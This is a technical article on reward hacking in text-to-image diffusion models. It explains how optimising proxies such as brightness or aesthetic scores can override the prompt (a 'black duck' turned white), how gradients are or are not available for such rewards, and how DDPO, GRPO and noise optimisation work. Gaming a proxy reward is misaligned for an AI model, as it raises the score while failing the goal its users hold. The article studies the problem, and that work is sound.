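# Reward hacking in text-to-image diffusion models optimised for brightness, aesthetic scores and other black-box rewards

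## How does a score steer an image generator, and when is the result reward hacking?

Text-to-image diffusion models are neural networks that generate an image from a written prompt. People often also want the image to have other qualities, such as being brighter, prettier, or smaller as a file. One way to get these is to write a function that scores each image, and then adjust the generation process to raise that score, called the reward. Reward hacking occurs when the reward rises but the image does not improve in the way the reward was meant to measure.

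In *Tuning-Free Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave Stable Diffusion v1.5, an openly available diffusion model, the prompt "black duck" and used brightness, the average value of all pixels in the image, as the reward. The initial image showed a black duck, but after 50 steps of optimisation the duck was white. Tang and colleagues present this as reward hacking. Brightness doesn't measure whether the image shows a black duck, so explaining exactly what went wrong requires some understanding of how the model generates the image.

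### From noise to picture

A diffusion model learns from pictures that its developers have spoiled with varying amounts of Gaussian noise, that is, random numbers drawn independently from a bell curve. The network learns to estimate the noise in a spoiled picture, and generation then runs the spoiling backwards. It starts from an array of pure noise, x_T, with no picture in it. At each step the network receives the current array, the step number and the prompt, and estimates which part of the array is noise. The sampling procedure removes some of that estimate and passes the result to the next step. In DDIM, the sampler that Tang and colleagues use, one step has the form

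x_{t−1} = a_t · x_t − b_t · ε_θ(x_t, t, c) + σ_t · z_t

Here ε_θ is the network's noise estimate, θ is its weights, c is the prompt, and a_t, b_t and σ_t are preset numbers that control how much changes at step t. The last term adds a little fresh noise, z_t. If σ_t is always zero, this term drops out and the starting noise alone determines the picture for a given prompt. Otherwise the picture also depends on the noise added later. In both cases one can collect the random numbers into a single list z and write the whole chain, 50 steps long in these experiments, as one function, image = M_θ(z).

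The prompt acts only through the network's estimates. Nothing in the chain compares the finished picture with the words, so anyone who wants that comparison needs a separate tool, and the usual one is CLIP. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers. Training pushed the list for a picture and the list for its own caption towards the same direction, and pushed mismatched lists apart. The CLIP score measures how well the two directions agree. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, define it as

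CLIP score = 2.5 × max(cos(caption, image), 0)

The cosines in practice run from roughly 0 to 0.4, so the formula multiplies them by 2.5 to spread them over the range from 0 to 1. A paper that leaves out this factor will report 0.3 where the formula gives 0.75.

The score is informative but fallible. Hessel and colleagues paired true captions with copies in which one noun was wrong (such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle"), and the true caption scored higher in 87.2% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. The captions described ordinary photographs, which are an easier test than heavily optimised images.

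### Changing the weights or changing the noise

The formula image = M_θ(z) shows two places where a reward can get a grip. Fine-tuning changes the weights θ so that pictures made from fresh noise score higher on average:

maximise over θ: the average of r(M_θ(z)) over random z

Noise optimisation leaves the weights alone and looks for a better z for one picture:

maximise over z: r(M_θ(z))

The duck turned white by noise optimisation. The Stable Diffusion weights were the same before and after, and the next user with the same prompt and ordinary noise would still get a black duck. Fine-tuning has a longer reach. It produces a new model, and whatever that model has picked up from the reward can show in every later image, including images for prompts that nobody used in the tuning. Tang and colleagues point to this limited stock of tuning prompts as a weakness, along with the cost of tuning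 again for each new reward. Noise optimisation has the opposite bill: no training at all, but a new search for every picture. (Some methods instead add a reward term to each denoising step. The weights stay fixed there too, but the map from noise to picture changes, so Tang and colleagues group these methods with fine-tuning.)

Another, much simpler way to use a score is best-of-N, which draws N pictures from the unaltered model, called the base model, and keeps the one with the highest reward. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compares this with noise optimisation. If high-reward pictures are rare, best-of-N wastes most of its draws. Noise optimisation can reach pictures that the base model would hardly ever produce, and according to Zhai and colleagues, this is also why it is more prone to reward hacking.

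### A proxy and the goal behind it

The idea of reward hacking is older than its use for image generators. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as its first formal definition. They start from a pair: a true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, and a proxy, which is what the system actually optimises. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

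J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A policy is a rule for acting, which for an image generator means its way of producing pictures, and J is the average reward a policy earns. In words, some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the owner values these outcomes at 1 and 2, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that omits only the kitchen is not hackable, because switching from one set of rooms to another can never raise the proxy while lowering the true total. Whether an omission makes a proxy hackable therefore depends on how much the missing part is worth relative to the parts that remain.

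Unhackable pairs are rare, however. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are allowed, including partly random ones, a pair is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. Nearly any useful reward is therefore hackable in principle, so hackability alone can't show whether a particular optimisation amounted to hacking. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) offer a test for this in *Correlated Proxies*. To count as a proxy, a reward must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. Hacking has occurred if the optimised policy then earns less true reward than the base policy did. One of their cases is a traffic simulator that uses average speed as a proxy for short commutes. The two are correlated among ordinary drivers, but an optimised policy blocks the on-ramps, which speeds up the motorway and leaves the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

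In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the same idea as a "proxy gap", the true reward minus the proxy. They call it hacking when optimisation moves a model towards outputs that maximise the proxy while degrading the true reward. The subtraction should not be taken too literally, because average pixel value and human liking have no common unit, but one can observe whether each rises or falls.

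Authors differ on whether the true reward has to fall for a result to count as reward hacking. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines hacking as scores rising while people judge the images to be worse. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a wider definition that requires only that scores rise without a matching improvement in perceived quality. The wider definition seems more useful for images, because a developer who watches only the score would mistake unchanged quality for progress just as easily as a decline.

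### Noise, style and sameness

A reward that is merely noisy is a different problem. If a score equalled human liking plus a random error unrelated to the picture, optimisation would be slower and the winning picture's score would be too high, but optimisation would not favour any particular kind of bad picture. Laidlaw and colleagues make the related point that a proxy that leads to mediocre results has not necessarily been hacked. The errors of a learned reward are more dangerous because they depend on what the picture contains, so an optimiser can find and exploit them. Optimising brightness still turned the duck white, even though brightness has no measurement error.

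A visible change of style is not always a hack, since someone who optimises for attractiveness may want stronger colours. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, an image generator that is not a diffusion model, on HPS, a predictor of human preference built on CLIP. The trained model made vivid backgrounds and striking colours, which is roughly what the reward was for. With too much emphasis on colour, the images became over-saturated, and objects lost their shape and their place in the scene. Hong and colleagues call this hacking. But training on HPS also raised Janus-Pro's score from 0.36 to 0.45 on WISE, a benchmark that rates images for realism among other things. By Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold, that is an improvement on the base model, at least on this measure, even though the pictures contained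 distorted tennis rackets and duplicated limbs. Whether a change counts as style or hacking therefore depends on what the user wanted and which model the result is compared with.

Loss of variety is the hardest of the three to keep separate, because the literature often conflates it with hacking. *PAST* (2026) describes hacking as high reward with outputs that lack "diversity or authenticity", and Wang and colleagues list mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's output to a few patterns, among the forms of hacking in image models. But Wang and colleagues also report a theoretical argument that pure reward maximisation pushes a model towards a single output. That argument applies even if the reward is accurate, since a perfect measure of how good one picture is would still favour producing the best picture again and again. This loss of variety is hacking only if variety was part of the goal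 and the reward left it out.

### Was the white duck a hack?

The same reasoning applies to the duck. The brightness reward doesn't include the prompt, so the white duck complies with it exactly. It is a hack only if the goal also includes the prompt, and then the prompt's weight matters. The table compares three imaginary pictures, with made-up brightness values and a 1 or 0 for whether the picture shows a black duck. The last two columns add the prompt value to brightness, first at full weight and then at a tenth.

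| Picture | Brightness | Black duck | Goal, prompt at full weight | Goal, prompt at one tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black duck on a dark pond | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Black duck on snow | 0.7 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| White duck on snow | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The reward ranks the white duck first regardless of the prompt's weight. By the user's preferences, the white duck comes last when the prompt has full weight, but first when the weight is a tenth, so choosing it is then not a problem. If the base model draws the two black ducks equally often, the white duck falls below the base model's average once the prompt's weight exceeds 0.45, and choosing it becomes a hack in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. Brightness also passes their test for a proxy here, because the brighter of the pictures that the base model draws is the better one. It fails the test for a user who wants a black duck and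 does not care about brightness. Optimising brightness for that user would be a mistake about what to optimise, and arguably not reward hacking.

Tang and colleagues expect that, without hacking, the samples would get brighter and still match the prompt. Zhai and colleagues likewise call it hacking when a generator asked for a picture of a fly, and optimised for an aesthetic score (a prediction of how people would rate the picture's looks), produces an attractive image with no fly in it. Counting such departures from the prompt as hacking seems right for most uses. The user presumably meant the prompt, and whoever wrote the reward left the prompt out because the generator was supposed to follow it. An image can also satisfy both the prompt and the reward, as the duck on snow shows.

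The white duck is good evidence that optimisation can override a prompt, but weak evidence of how often this happens with a reward that somebody would choose for its own sake. Tang and colleagues chose rewards that contradict the prompt because the contradiction makes the failure easier to trigger, and Zhai and colleagues describe the brightness and darkness rewards as stress tests.

### Two sources of hacking

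Tang and colleagues distinguish two types of reward hacking. In the first, the fault lies in the reward function, which has shortcuts that let optimised pictures score high while remaining barely distinguishable from what the base model usually produces. In the second, which they call out-of-distribution reward hacking, the optimised pictures are ones the base model would almost never have produced. In noise optimisation, they trace this second type to noise vectors that random sampling would almost never produce.

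Tang and colleagues give the white duck as an example of the out-of-distribution type. Stable Diffusion will readily draw a white duck on request, so the picture is out of distribution only relative to the prompt "black duck". Tang and colleagues evidently mean it this way, because in their later experiments they use the CLIP score between image and prompt to gauge how far out of distribution an image is. The prompt therefore helps define both the goal and the distribution that the picture is supposed to have left.

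With learned rewards, the two types are harder to tell apart. Ba and colleagues found that four reward models agreed with human choices between images at rates ranging from 60.3% for CLIP to 88.5% for the best model. They suspect the weaker models are easier to exploit. This disagreement is a fault in the reward on fairly normal pictures. But Zhai and colleagues note that reward models learn to judge the kinds of images the base model originally produces and become unreliable on others. An otherwise decent reward model may therefore be badly wrong about a picture that has left that distribution, and a high aesthetic score on a strange image can come from both faults.

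## Are aesthetic scores and brightness really non-differentiable?

Brightness and aesthetic scores both have gradients, and researchers have optimised both by following them. "Non-differentiable" better describes the size of a JPEG file, though even that depends a lot on how the compression is implemented. Aesthetic scores tend to be called non-differentiable because a method doesn't use their gradients, or because the experimenters deliberately hid them.

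A reward r is differentiable if, for each pixel value x_i, one can state how fast the score changes when that value changes slightly. This rate is the partial derivative ∂r/∂x_i, and the full list of them is the gradient. An optimiser doesn't adjust pixels directly, so it also has to know how the pixels depend on the noise z (or on the model's weights). Backpropagation supplies this by working backwards from the score through every operation that produced it and multiplying the slopes along the way. For one entry z_j of the noise, the result is

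∂r/∂z_j = Σ_i (∂r/∂x_i) · (∂x_i/∂z_j)

The first factor comes from the reward and the second from the generator. As Tang and colleagues point out, the path from noise to picture is differentiable, so only the first can be missing.

### The slope of brightness

For brightness the first factor takes one line to derive. With n pixel values,

r(x) = (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n) / n, so ∂r/∂x_i = 1/n

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has three values per pixel, so n = 786,432 and each partial derivative is about 0.0000013. The slope is small because each value contributes little to the average, but raising all the values by 0.1 still raises the score by 0.1. The darkness reward has the same slope with a minus sign.

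The gradient is also 1/n at every pixel of every picture, whether it shows a black duck, a white duck or a blank sheet, so it contains no information about what the picture shows. In the formula for ∂r/∂z_j, 1/n factors out of the sum, and the rest depends only on how the generator's picture responds to a change in the noise. The generator therefore determines whether the duck or the pond brightens first. The gradient stays the same as the picture whitens, except where software clips pixel values at the top of their range.

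### How the aesthetic score is built

LAION, a non-profit that publishes open image datasets, created the aesthetic score to pick out attractive pictures from billions of web images. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes small models that predict how people answered the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" These models take as input the list of numbers that CLIP's image network produces for a picture.

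The first version, V1, was a linear model fitted to 5,000 rated images from Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC), a collection of AI-generated pictures. The team trained V2 on 176,000 image-rating pairs from SAC, which had grown in the meantime, 15,000 rated logos, and AVA, a set of 250,000 photographs from the website dpchallenge.com. They also tried networks with non-linear steps between the layers. Some of these predicted the ratings slightly more accurately, but the team kept a linear model because they thought its top-ranked images looked best. The score therefore reflects its makers' taste as well as the raters'. Stable Diffusion V1, one of the models that people now optimise with this score, was itself trained on the images that V2 had scored at 5 or higher.

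Later papers' descriptions of the predictor don't quite match. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) calls it a linear model trained on 176,000 human ratings. That is far more ratings than V1 was trained on, and it counts only the SAC portion of V2's training data. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) describes a feed-forward network trained on a variety of human-labelled sources, which fits V2. Tang and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues cite the LAION-5B dataset paper for the score, which doesn't show which version they used.

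"Linear model" and "feed-forward network" can both be correct. IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, a port of V2 to a library of image-quality measures, has five layers that turn CLIP's 768 numbers into 1,024, then 128, 64, 16 and finally one. The non-linear steps between them are still in the file, but only as comments that the program skips. Without those steps, five linear layers in a row amount to a single linear formula. If u(x) is CLIP's list of numbers for image x, scaled to length 1, the score is

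r(x) = w · u(x) + b

where w is a fixed list of weights and b a constant. Nothing in this formula stops the score at 10.

Gradients pass through it easily. Write e for CLIP's output before the scaling. The slope of the score with respect to e is

∂r/∂e = (w − (w · u) u) / |e|

The subtraction is needed because lengthening e doesn't change the score, and only turning it towards w raises the score. Backpropagation then carries this gradient through CLIP to the pixels. This step presents no obstacle, because CLIP had to be differentiable for its developers to train it. The gradient of the aesthetic score differs from picture to picture, unlike the gradient of brightness.

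Clark and colleagues used this gradient to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4. They report raising the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than the reinforcement learning of Black and colleagues, which uses only the score. They obtained new results from Black and colleagues for this comparison because the aesthetic reward in the original experiments had a bug. The aesthetic scores in the original paper are therefore a poor baseline for later work.

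A differentiable reward does not guarantee useful gradients. Clark and colleagues also fine-tuned on version 2 of the preference predictor HPS, where the unaltered model scores 0.270. Backpropagating through all 50 denoising steps raised the score to 0.303, while backpropagating through only the last step raised it to 0.347, although the reward was equally differentiable in both runs. Their analysis suggests that the long chain of denoising steps caused the problem, since the gradients became extremely large as they passed back through more steps.

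### Why JPEG file size is different

Black and colleagues also minimised or maximised the size of the image file after JPEG compression, a reward that is much harder to differentiate. JPEG converts the colours into one channel for lightness and two for colour. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a preset step size, rounds the result to a whole number, and packs the whole numbers into as few bits as it can. The rounding blocks the gradient. *The Rate-Distortion-Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) notes that the colour conversion and the wave transform are matrix multiplications, and so differentiable.

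Suppose a pattern's strength, divided by its step size, is 3.7. JPEG rounds it to 4. If a small change to the image raises it to 3.8, JPEG still rounds it to 4 and the file size doesn't change, so the slope is (4 − 4) / 0.1 = 0. The result jumps only when the value crosses 3.5 or 4.5, where the slope is undefined. Since backpropagation multiplies slopes, a zero at this step makes the whole product zero. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), a paper on protecting photographs from deepfake tools, reports that the measured gradient through standard JPEG was exactly zero at every pixel.

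Programmers can get around the rounding. The method in *MetaCloak-JPEG* rounds as usual when computing the image but uses a slope of 1 when working backwards, after which every pixel had a non-zero gradient. *The Rate-Distortion-Accuracy Tradeoff* replaces the rounded value with

round(v) + (v − round(v))³

which turns 3.7 into 3.973 and 3.8 into 3.992, so the output moves a little when the input does. *Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision* (2026) describes a version with soft quantisers in place of the rounding, which makes the whole codec differentiable everywhere. These devices give a gradient to the picture that comes out of decompression. The number of bytes also depends on the final packing, which needs an approximation of its own.

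Clark and colleagues took this route in 2023. They rewrote JPEG compression and decompression in JAX, a programming library that computes gradients automatically, and fine-tuned a model to produce compressible images. But their reward was not file size. They fixed the compression ratio at 4 to 1 and penalised the squared difference between the image and its decompressed copy:

r(x) = −‖x − JPEG(x)‖²

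Simple pictures lose little in compression, so this reward and file size should favour similar images, but the two are different functions. Changing the reward may matter as much as the new code. In the example above, 3.7 and 3.8 both round to 4, but their squared rounding errors are 0.09 and 0.04, so the squared error has a slope even where the rounded value is flat.

Rounding can also remove the gradient from a reward that has one. If a program rounds each pixel value to one of 256 whole numbers before computing the average, brightness becomes a step function too. So whether a reward is differentiable in practice depends partly on the program that computes it.

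### No gradient, a hidden one or an unused one

An optimiser may work without a gradient for three reasons: no useful gradient exists, one exists but the optimiser can't access it, or one is available but the method doesn't use it. The table sorts six common rewards into these cases.

| Reward | Does a useful gradient exist? | Usual reason for working without it |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Yes, 1/n for every pixel value | The method ignores it |
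| Aesthetic score | Yes, through CLIP | The method ignores it, or the score comes from an online service |
| JPEG file size | No, unless an approximation replaces the rounding | None exists |
| Number of objects | No, but the detector's confidence has one | None exists |
| Closed vision-language judge | Sometimes, inside the provider's system | The provider hides it |
| Human rating | No | None exists |

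An object count behaves much like rounding. If a detector finds three possible strawberries with confidences of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.45, a program that counts everything above 0.50 returns 2. If the third confidence rises to 0.49, the count stays at 2, but the sum of the confidences rises from 2.15 to 2.19. Clark and colleagues used such a sum, from the object detector OWL-ViT, as a reward and optimised it using its gradient.

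Vision-language models, which take a picture and produce text about it, are harder to classify as differentiable or non-differentiable. Tang and colleagues give online services and procedures such as JPEG compression as the two typical sources of missing gradients. The provider of an online model could compute how the probability of the answer "yes" changes with each pixel, but a customer who receives only the answer can't. Text output causes a further problem. One reward in Black and colleagues' work asks LLaVA, an openly available vision-language model, to describe the image, and measures how close the description is to the prompt. A tiny change to the pixels normally leaves the wording unchanged, so the score is flat in places even for someone who has LLaVA's weights.

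Human ratings have no formula to differentiate, so the usual approach is to train a model that predicts them and use that model's gradient. The aesthetic predictor is such a model. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (Jia, Nan and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to any reward. Its method ranks pairs of generated images by the original reward, trains a network to score the winner of each pair higher, and fine-tunes the generator with that network's gradient. The gradient's quality is limited by how well the network approximates the reward, and the method keeps retraining the network as the generator's images change.

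### Where the loose label comes from

Much of the confusion comes from calling a reward black-box because the method used on it treats it that way. Black and colleagues say that their algorithm, DDPO, needs "only a black-box reward function", and they apply it in the same way to file size, the aesthetic score and the LLaVA reward. That describes what DDPO requires, not whether a given reward has a gradient. Clark and colleagues accept that needing only a black-box reward makes reinforcement learning flexible, but they argue that many rewards are differentiable or have a differentiable approximation, and that ignoring the gradient in those cases discards useful information.

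Tang and colleagues' experiment on non-differentiable rewards uses JPEG file size, which they call intrinsically non-differentiable, and the aesthetic score, which they treat as non-differentiable to imitate a predictor that customers can reach only through an online service. Elsewhere in the paper, they optimise the aesthetic score with its true gradient, which takes substantially fewer steps. A reader who sees only the non-differentiable experiment could easily conclude that the aesthetic score has no gradient.

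Zhai and colleagues optimise brightness, darkness and the aesthetic score by gradient, and use their method for non-differentiable rewards only for JPEG compressibility. But they use "non-differentiable" and "black-box" almost interchangeably when they describe that method. Jia and colleagues' phrase for incompressibility, "not naturally differentiable", is more careful because it allows for a differentiable substitute. "Black-box" is the accurate term for an aesthetic score behind an online service, because the optimiser receives only the score, although anyone who downloads the predictor can still compute the gradient.

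## How is a diffusion model optimised without the reward's gradient?

Without the reward's gradient, an optimiser has to work by trial and error. It generates several images and uses their scores to decide what to keep or change. The simplest method only chooses among finished images. Others retrain the model on its better images, adjust the noise from which a single image is generated, or intervene during generation. Every score requires at least part of a generation run, so it matters how much improvement a method gets from each one.

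### Choosing the best images, or imitating them

Best-of-N needs nothing from the reward except a ranking. From N random noise vectors it keeps

z* = the z_i with the highest r(M_θ(z_i)), for i = 1, …, N

If a fraction p of the base model's images for a prompt have the desired quality, the chance that at least one of N images has it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 1% and N is 50, the chance is about 40%.

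Zhai and colleagues ran best-of-N on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with 45 animal prompts. The mean aesthetic score was 5.37 for the unaltered model, 6.04 for the best of 30 images, 6.08 for the best of 40 and 6.11 for the best of 50. Going from 30 images to 50 therefore raised the mean score by only 0.07. Drawing 50 images took 1.64 minutes on one A100 GPU.

These figures fit a bell curve. If scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.33, the expected best of 30, 40 and 50 draws matches all three results to within about 0.01. A score of 7 lies almost five standard deviations above the mean on this curve, so a random image would reach it about once in 2.4 million draws. At two seconds per image, that would take nearly two months. Real scores may not follow the curve that far from the mean, but it predicts a best score of 6.4 from 800 images. In *Training-Free Diffusion Model Alignment with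 Sampling Demons*, Yeh, Lee and Chen (2025) put the practical limit of random sampling from the similar Stable Diffusion v1.4 at about 6.5, after scoring more than 800 images.

Best-of-N also starts from nothing for every new image. Reward-weighted regression makes the improvement permanent by training the model on its own better images. Each round generates a batch of images and then repeats ordinary diffusion training on them. The only change is a weight w on each image's loss:

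loss = w(x_0, c) · ‖μ̃(x_0, x_t) − μ_θ(x_t, c, t)‖²

Here x_0 is the finished image, μ̃ is the correct result of the denoising step and μ_θ is the network's prediction of it. Black and colleagues tried two kinds of weight:

w = exp(β r(x_0, c)) / Z, or w = 1 if r(x_0, c) ≥ C and 0 otherwise

Z scales the weights so that they add up to 1. With β at 0.2, the value used in the experiments, one extra point of reward multiplies an image's weight by about 1.22. In the threshold version, C was set separately for each prompt so that only the top tenth of images counted, or about 1,000 of the 10,000 in a round. The two versions performed about equally well.

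Stable Diffusion normally uses classifier-free guidance, which makes two noise estimates at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them. When Black and colleagues trained only the estimate with the prompt, results deteriorated quickly after the first round. They suspect that each update upset the balance between the two estimates, which then produced worse training images for the next round. Training the combined estimate fixed the problem.

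A deeper weakness is that the diffusion loss is only a bound on the log-probability of an image. When a model's image probabilities can be computed exactly, this kind of weighting approximately maximises the reward while limiting how far the model moves. Because the diffusion loss gives only a bound, Black and colleagues conclude that the method optimises the reward "very approximately".

### DDPO treats denoising as a series of decisions

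Black and colleagues' method, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), computes exact probabilities for individual denoising steps. At each step, the sampler computes a centre for the next array and adds Gaussian noise of known size, so the formula for a bell curve gives the probability of the result. The probability of a finished image is impractical to compute, because it would require adding up every path of noisy arrays that could lead to that image.

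DDPO therefore describes generation in the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions:

- The state is the prompt c, the step number t and the current array x_t.
- The action is the next array, x_{t−1}.
- The policy is the sampler's bell curve, p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = Normal(μ_θ(x_t, c, t), σ_t² I).
- The reward is r(x_0, c) after the last step and zero after every earlier one.

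The aim is to change θ so that the average reward rises. An identity from calculus, ∇p = p · ∇log p, makes this possible without differentiating the reward:

∇_θ Σ_x p_θ(x) r(x) = Σ_x p_θ(x) r(x) ∇_θ log p_θ(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own samples, so one can estimate it by generating images. The reward appears in it only as a number to multiply by. The log-probability of a whole path is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, which gives the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE:

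∇_θ J = average of [ r(x_0, c) · Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

("Score" in this name means the slope of a log-probability and has nothing to do with the image's score.) For a bell curve, each term in the sum is

∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = (x_{t−1} − μ_θ) / σ_t² · ∇_θ μ_θ

The difference x_{t−1} − μ_θ is the random noise that the sampler added at that step. The update moves μ_θ in the direction of this noise if the image scores well, and in the opposite direction if it scores badly. DDPO can't learn from a sampler with σ_t set to zero, because that sampler adds no noise.

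All 50 steps receive the same credit, although many of the nudges probably had little effect on the score. The method therefore has to average over many images to separate the helpful nudges from the others. Black and colleagues generated 256 images per round, and reaching 50,000 took about four hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

### A worked example with one pixel

Suppose an image is a single pixel, generation takes a single step, and the reward is brightness, so r(x) = x. The policy is a bell curve with centre μ = 0.5 and standard deviation σ = 0.1, and only μ is trained. Four draws give 0.38, 0.47, 0.55 and 0.64, so the mean reward is 0.51.

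| Sampled x | Reward | Reward minus mean | (x − μ) / σ² | Product of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 0.38 | −0.13 | −12 | 1.56 |
| 0.47 | 0.47 | −0.04 | −3 | 0.12 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 14 | 1.82 |

The estimated gradient is the average of the last column, 0.925. With a step size of 0.02, the centre moves from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.925 = 0.5185, so the next four pixels will tend to be slightly brighter.

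The exact gradient is 1, because raising μ raises the average brightness by the same amount. The calculation used only the pairing of higher rewards with upward nudges, not that fact. With only four samples the estimate is rough, and another four could easily give 0.3 or 1.5.

Subtracting the mean makes the estimate much less noisy. The raw rewards would have given an estimate of 1.435. If the reward were x + 10, which ranks every pixel in the same order, the raw estimate would be 11.435, but the estimate with the mean subtracted would still be 0.925. DDPO keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, measures how much better an image did than usual for that prompt. Without this adjustment, prompts that always score well would have too much influence.

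### Reusing images with importance weights and clipping

The score-function estimator is valid only for images from the current model. After one update, the 256 images come from a slightly outdated model, and strictly speaking one would have to discard them. Black and colleagues' second version of DDPO gets more out of each round by correcting for the mismatch. It multiplies each step's term by the ratio

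ρ_t = p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) / p_θ_old(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

where θ_old are the weights that generated the image. This is importance weighting: a step that the updated model would take more often than the old one counts for more. DDPO splits the 256 images into four batches of 64 and makes one update with each, so the ratio starts to matter from the second batch on.

The correction becomes unreliable when the two models differ too much. DDPO borrows a remedy from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. For an image with advantage A, it maximises

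min( ρ_t A, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" cuts the ratio off at the two limits. Once a good step has become more than 1 + ε times as likely as before, making it likelier still gains nothing, so its gradient is zero. The same happens to a bad step whose ratio has fallen below 1 − ε.

In the one-pixel example, moving the centre to 0.5185 makes the draw of 0.64 about 1.27 times as likely and the draw of 0.38 about 0.79 times as likely. With ε at 0.2, a common choice in other applications, neither would contribute to a second update that reused the four draws, but the two middle draws still would. Black and colleagues needed a far smaller range, ε = 0.0001, which would exclude all four, so their actual updates are tiny.

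Clipping limits how far the model moves within a round, but θ_old is replaced at the start of the next one. Nothing in the formula keeps the model close to the base model, so changes can accumulate over the almost 200 rounds that 50,000 images allow.

Black and colleagues compared how well the methods performed for a given number of scored images when increasing JPEG file size, decreasing it, and raising the aesthetic score. Both versions of DDPO beat both versions of reward-weighted regression on every task, and DDPO with importance weighting did slightly better than DDPO with the plain estimator. However, regression generated 10,000 images before each round of training and DDPO only 256, so Black and colleagues also ran regression with smaller rounds. This helped up to a point, but regression never reached DDPO's level.

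DDPO can reinforce only what the model already sometimes produces. The base model never succeeded with the prompt "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would probably have achieved nothing. The model improved on it because the training set also contained easier prompts, and what it learned from those carried over.

### Group-relative methods

More recent methods calculate the advantage from a group of images generated for the same prompt at the same time. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which originated in the training of language models, generates G outputs and sets

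A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

For language models, the group's mean replaced a second network that predicted the expected reward. DDPO never had such a network, so the change is smaller for image generators. DDPO's running mean includes scores from earlier versions of the model, whereas a group's mean reflects only the current version. The rest of the update, including the ratios and clipping, stays much the same.

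Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both from 2025, applied this approach to flow-matching models. These models are closely related to diffusion models but normally generate without adding noise along the way, so a policy gradient has no random variation to use. Both methods switch to a noisy sampler designed to keep the same distribution of arrays at each step. Flow-GRPO also saves time by using fewer denoising steps during training than for the final images.

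Flow-GRPO used three rewards. One uses an object detector to check which objects appear and how they are arranged, another measures the accuracy of text in the image, and the third is PickScore, a model that predicts which of two images people prefer. PickScore has a useful gradient, but Flow-GRPO does not use it. DanceGRPO used human-preference predictors and CLIP-based scores for images, and quality predictors for video.

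Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the model train as hard on reward differences too small to be meaningful as on large ones. In the one-pixel example, the four advantages are −1.35, −0.42, 0.42 and 1.35, and they would be the same if the rewards differed by a thousandth as much.

Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, proposes a related method called leave-one-out PPO, or LOOP. Gupta describes a trade-off: PPO is expensive and needs several networks in memory at once, while REINFORCE is cheap to compute but noisy and needs many samples. LOOP is meant to combine the low cost of REINFORCE with PPO's better use of samples. A leave-one-out baseline compares each image with the average of the others:

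A_i = r_i − (sum of the other rewards) / (G − 1)

When the mean excludes an image's own reward, the advantage of the brightest pixel in the example becomes 0.64 − 0.467 = 0.173 instead of 0.13, and the gradient estimate rises from 0.925 to 1.23. This is further from the true value of 1 for these four draws, but the method is correct on average. Including an image's own reward shrinks the estimate to three quarters of its proper size for a group of four. This matters little, because a larger step size would compensate.

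### Noise optimisation with an estimated gradient

Direct noise optimisation (DNO), the method with which Tang and colleagues turned the black duck white, starts from ordinary Gaussian noise and repeats

z ← z + ℓ · ∇_z r(M_θ(z))

where ℓ is the step size. In practice the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each number, takes the place of this plain step. Backpropagation through 50 denoising steps would normally exhaust the memory, so the software stores only part of the intermediate results and recomputes the rest when it needs them.

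Tang and colleagues optimise the starting noise together with the fresh noise added at every step, which gives them about 50 times as many numbers to adjust as the starting noise alone. They found this much faster. Its optimum also can't be lower, because one can always choose added noise that reproduces what the noiseless sampler would have done.

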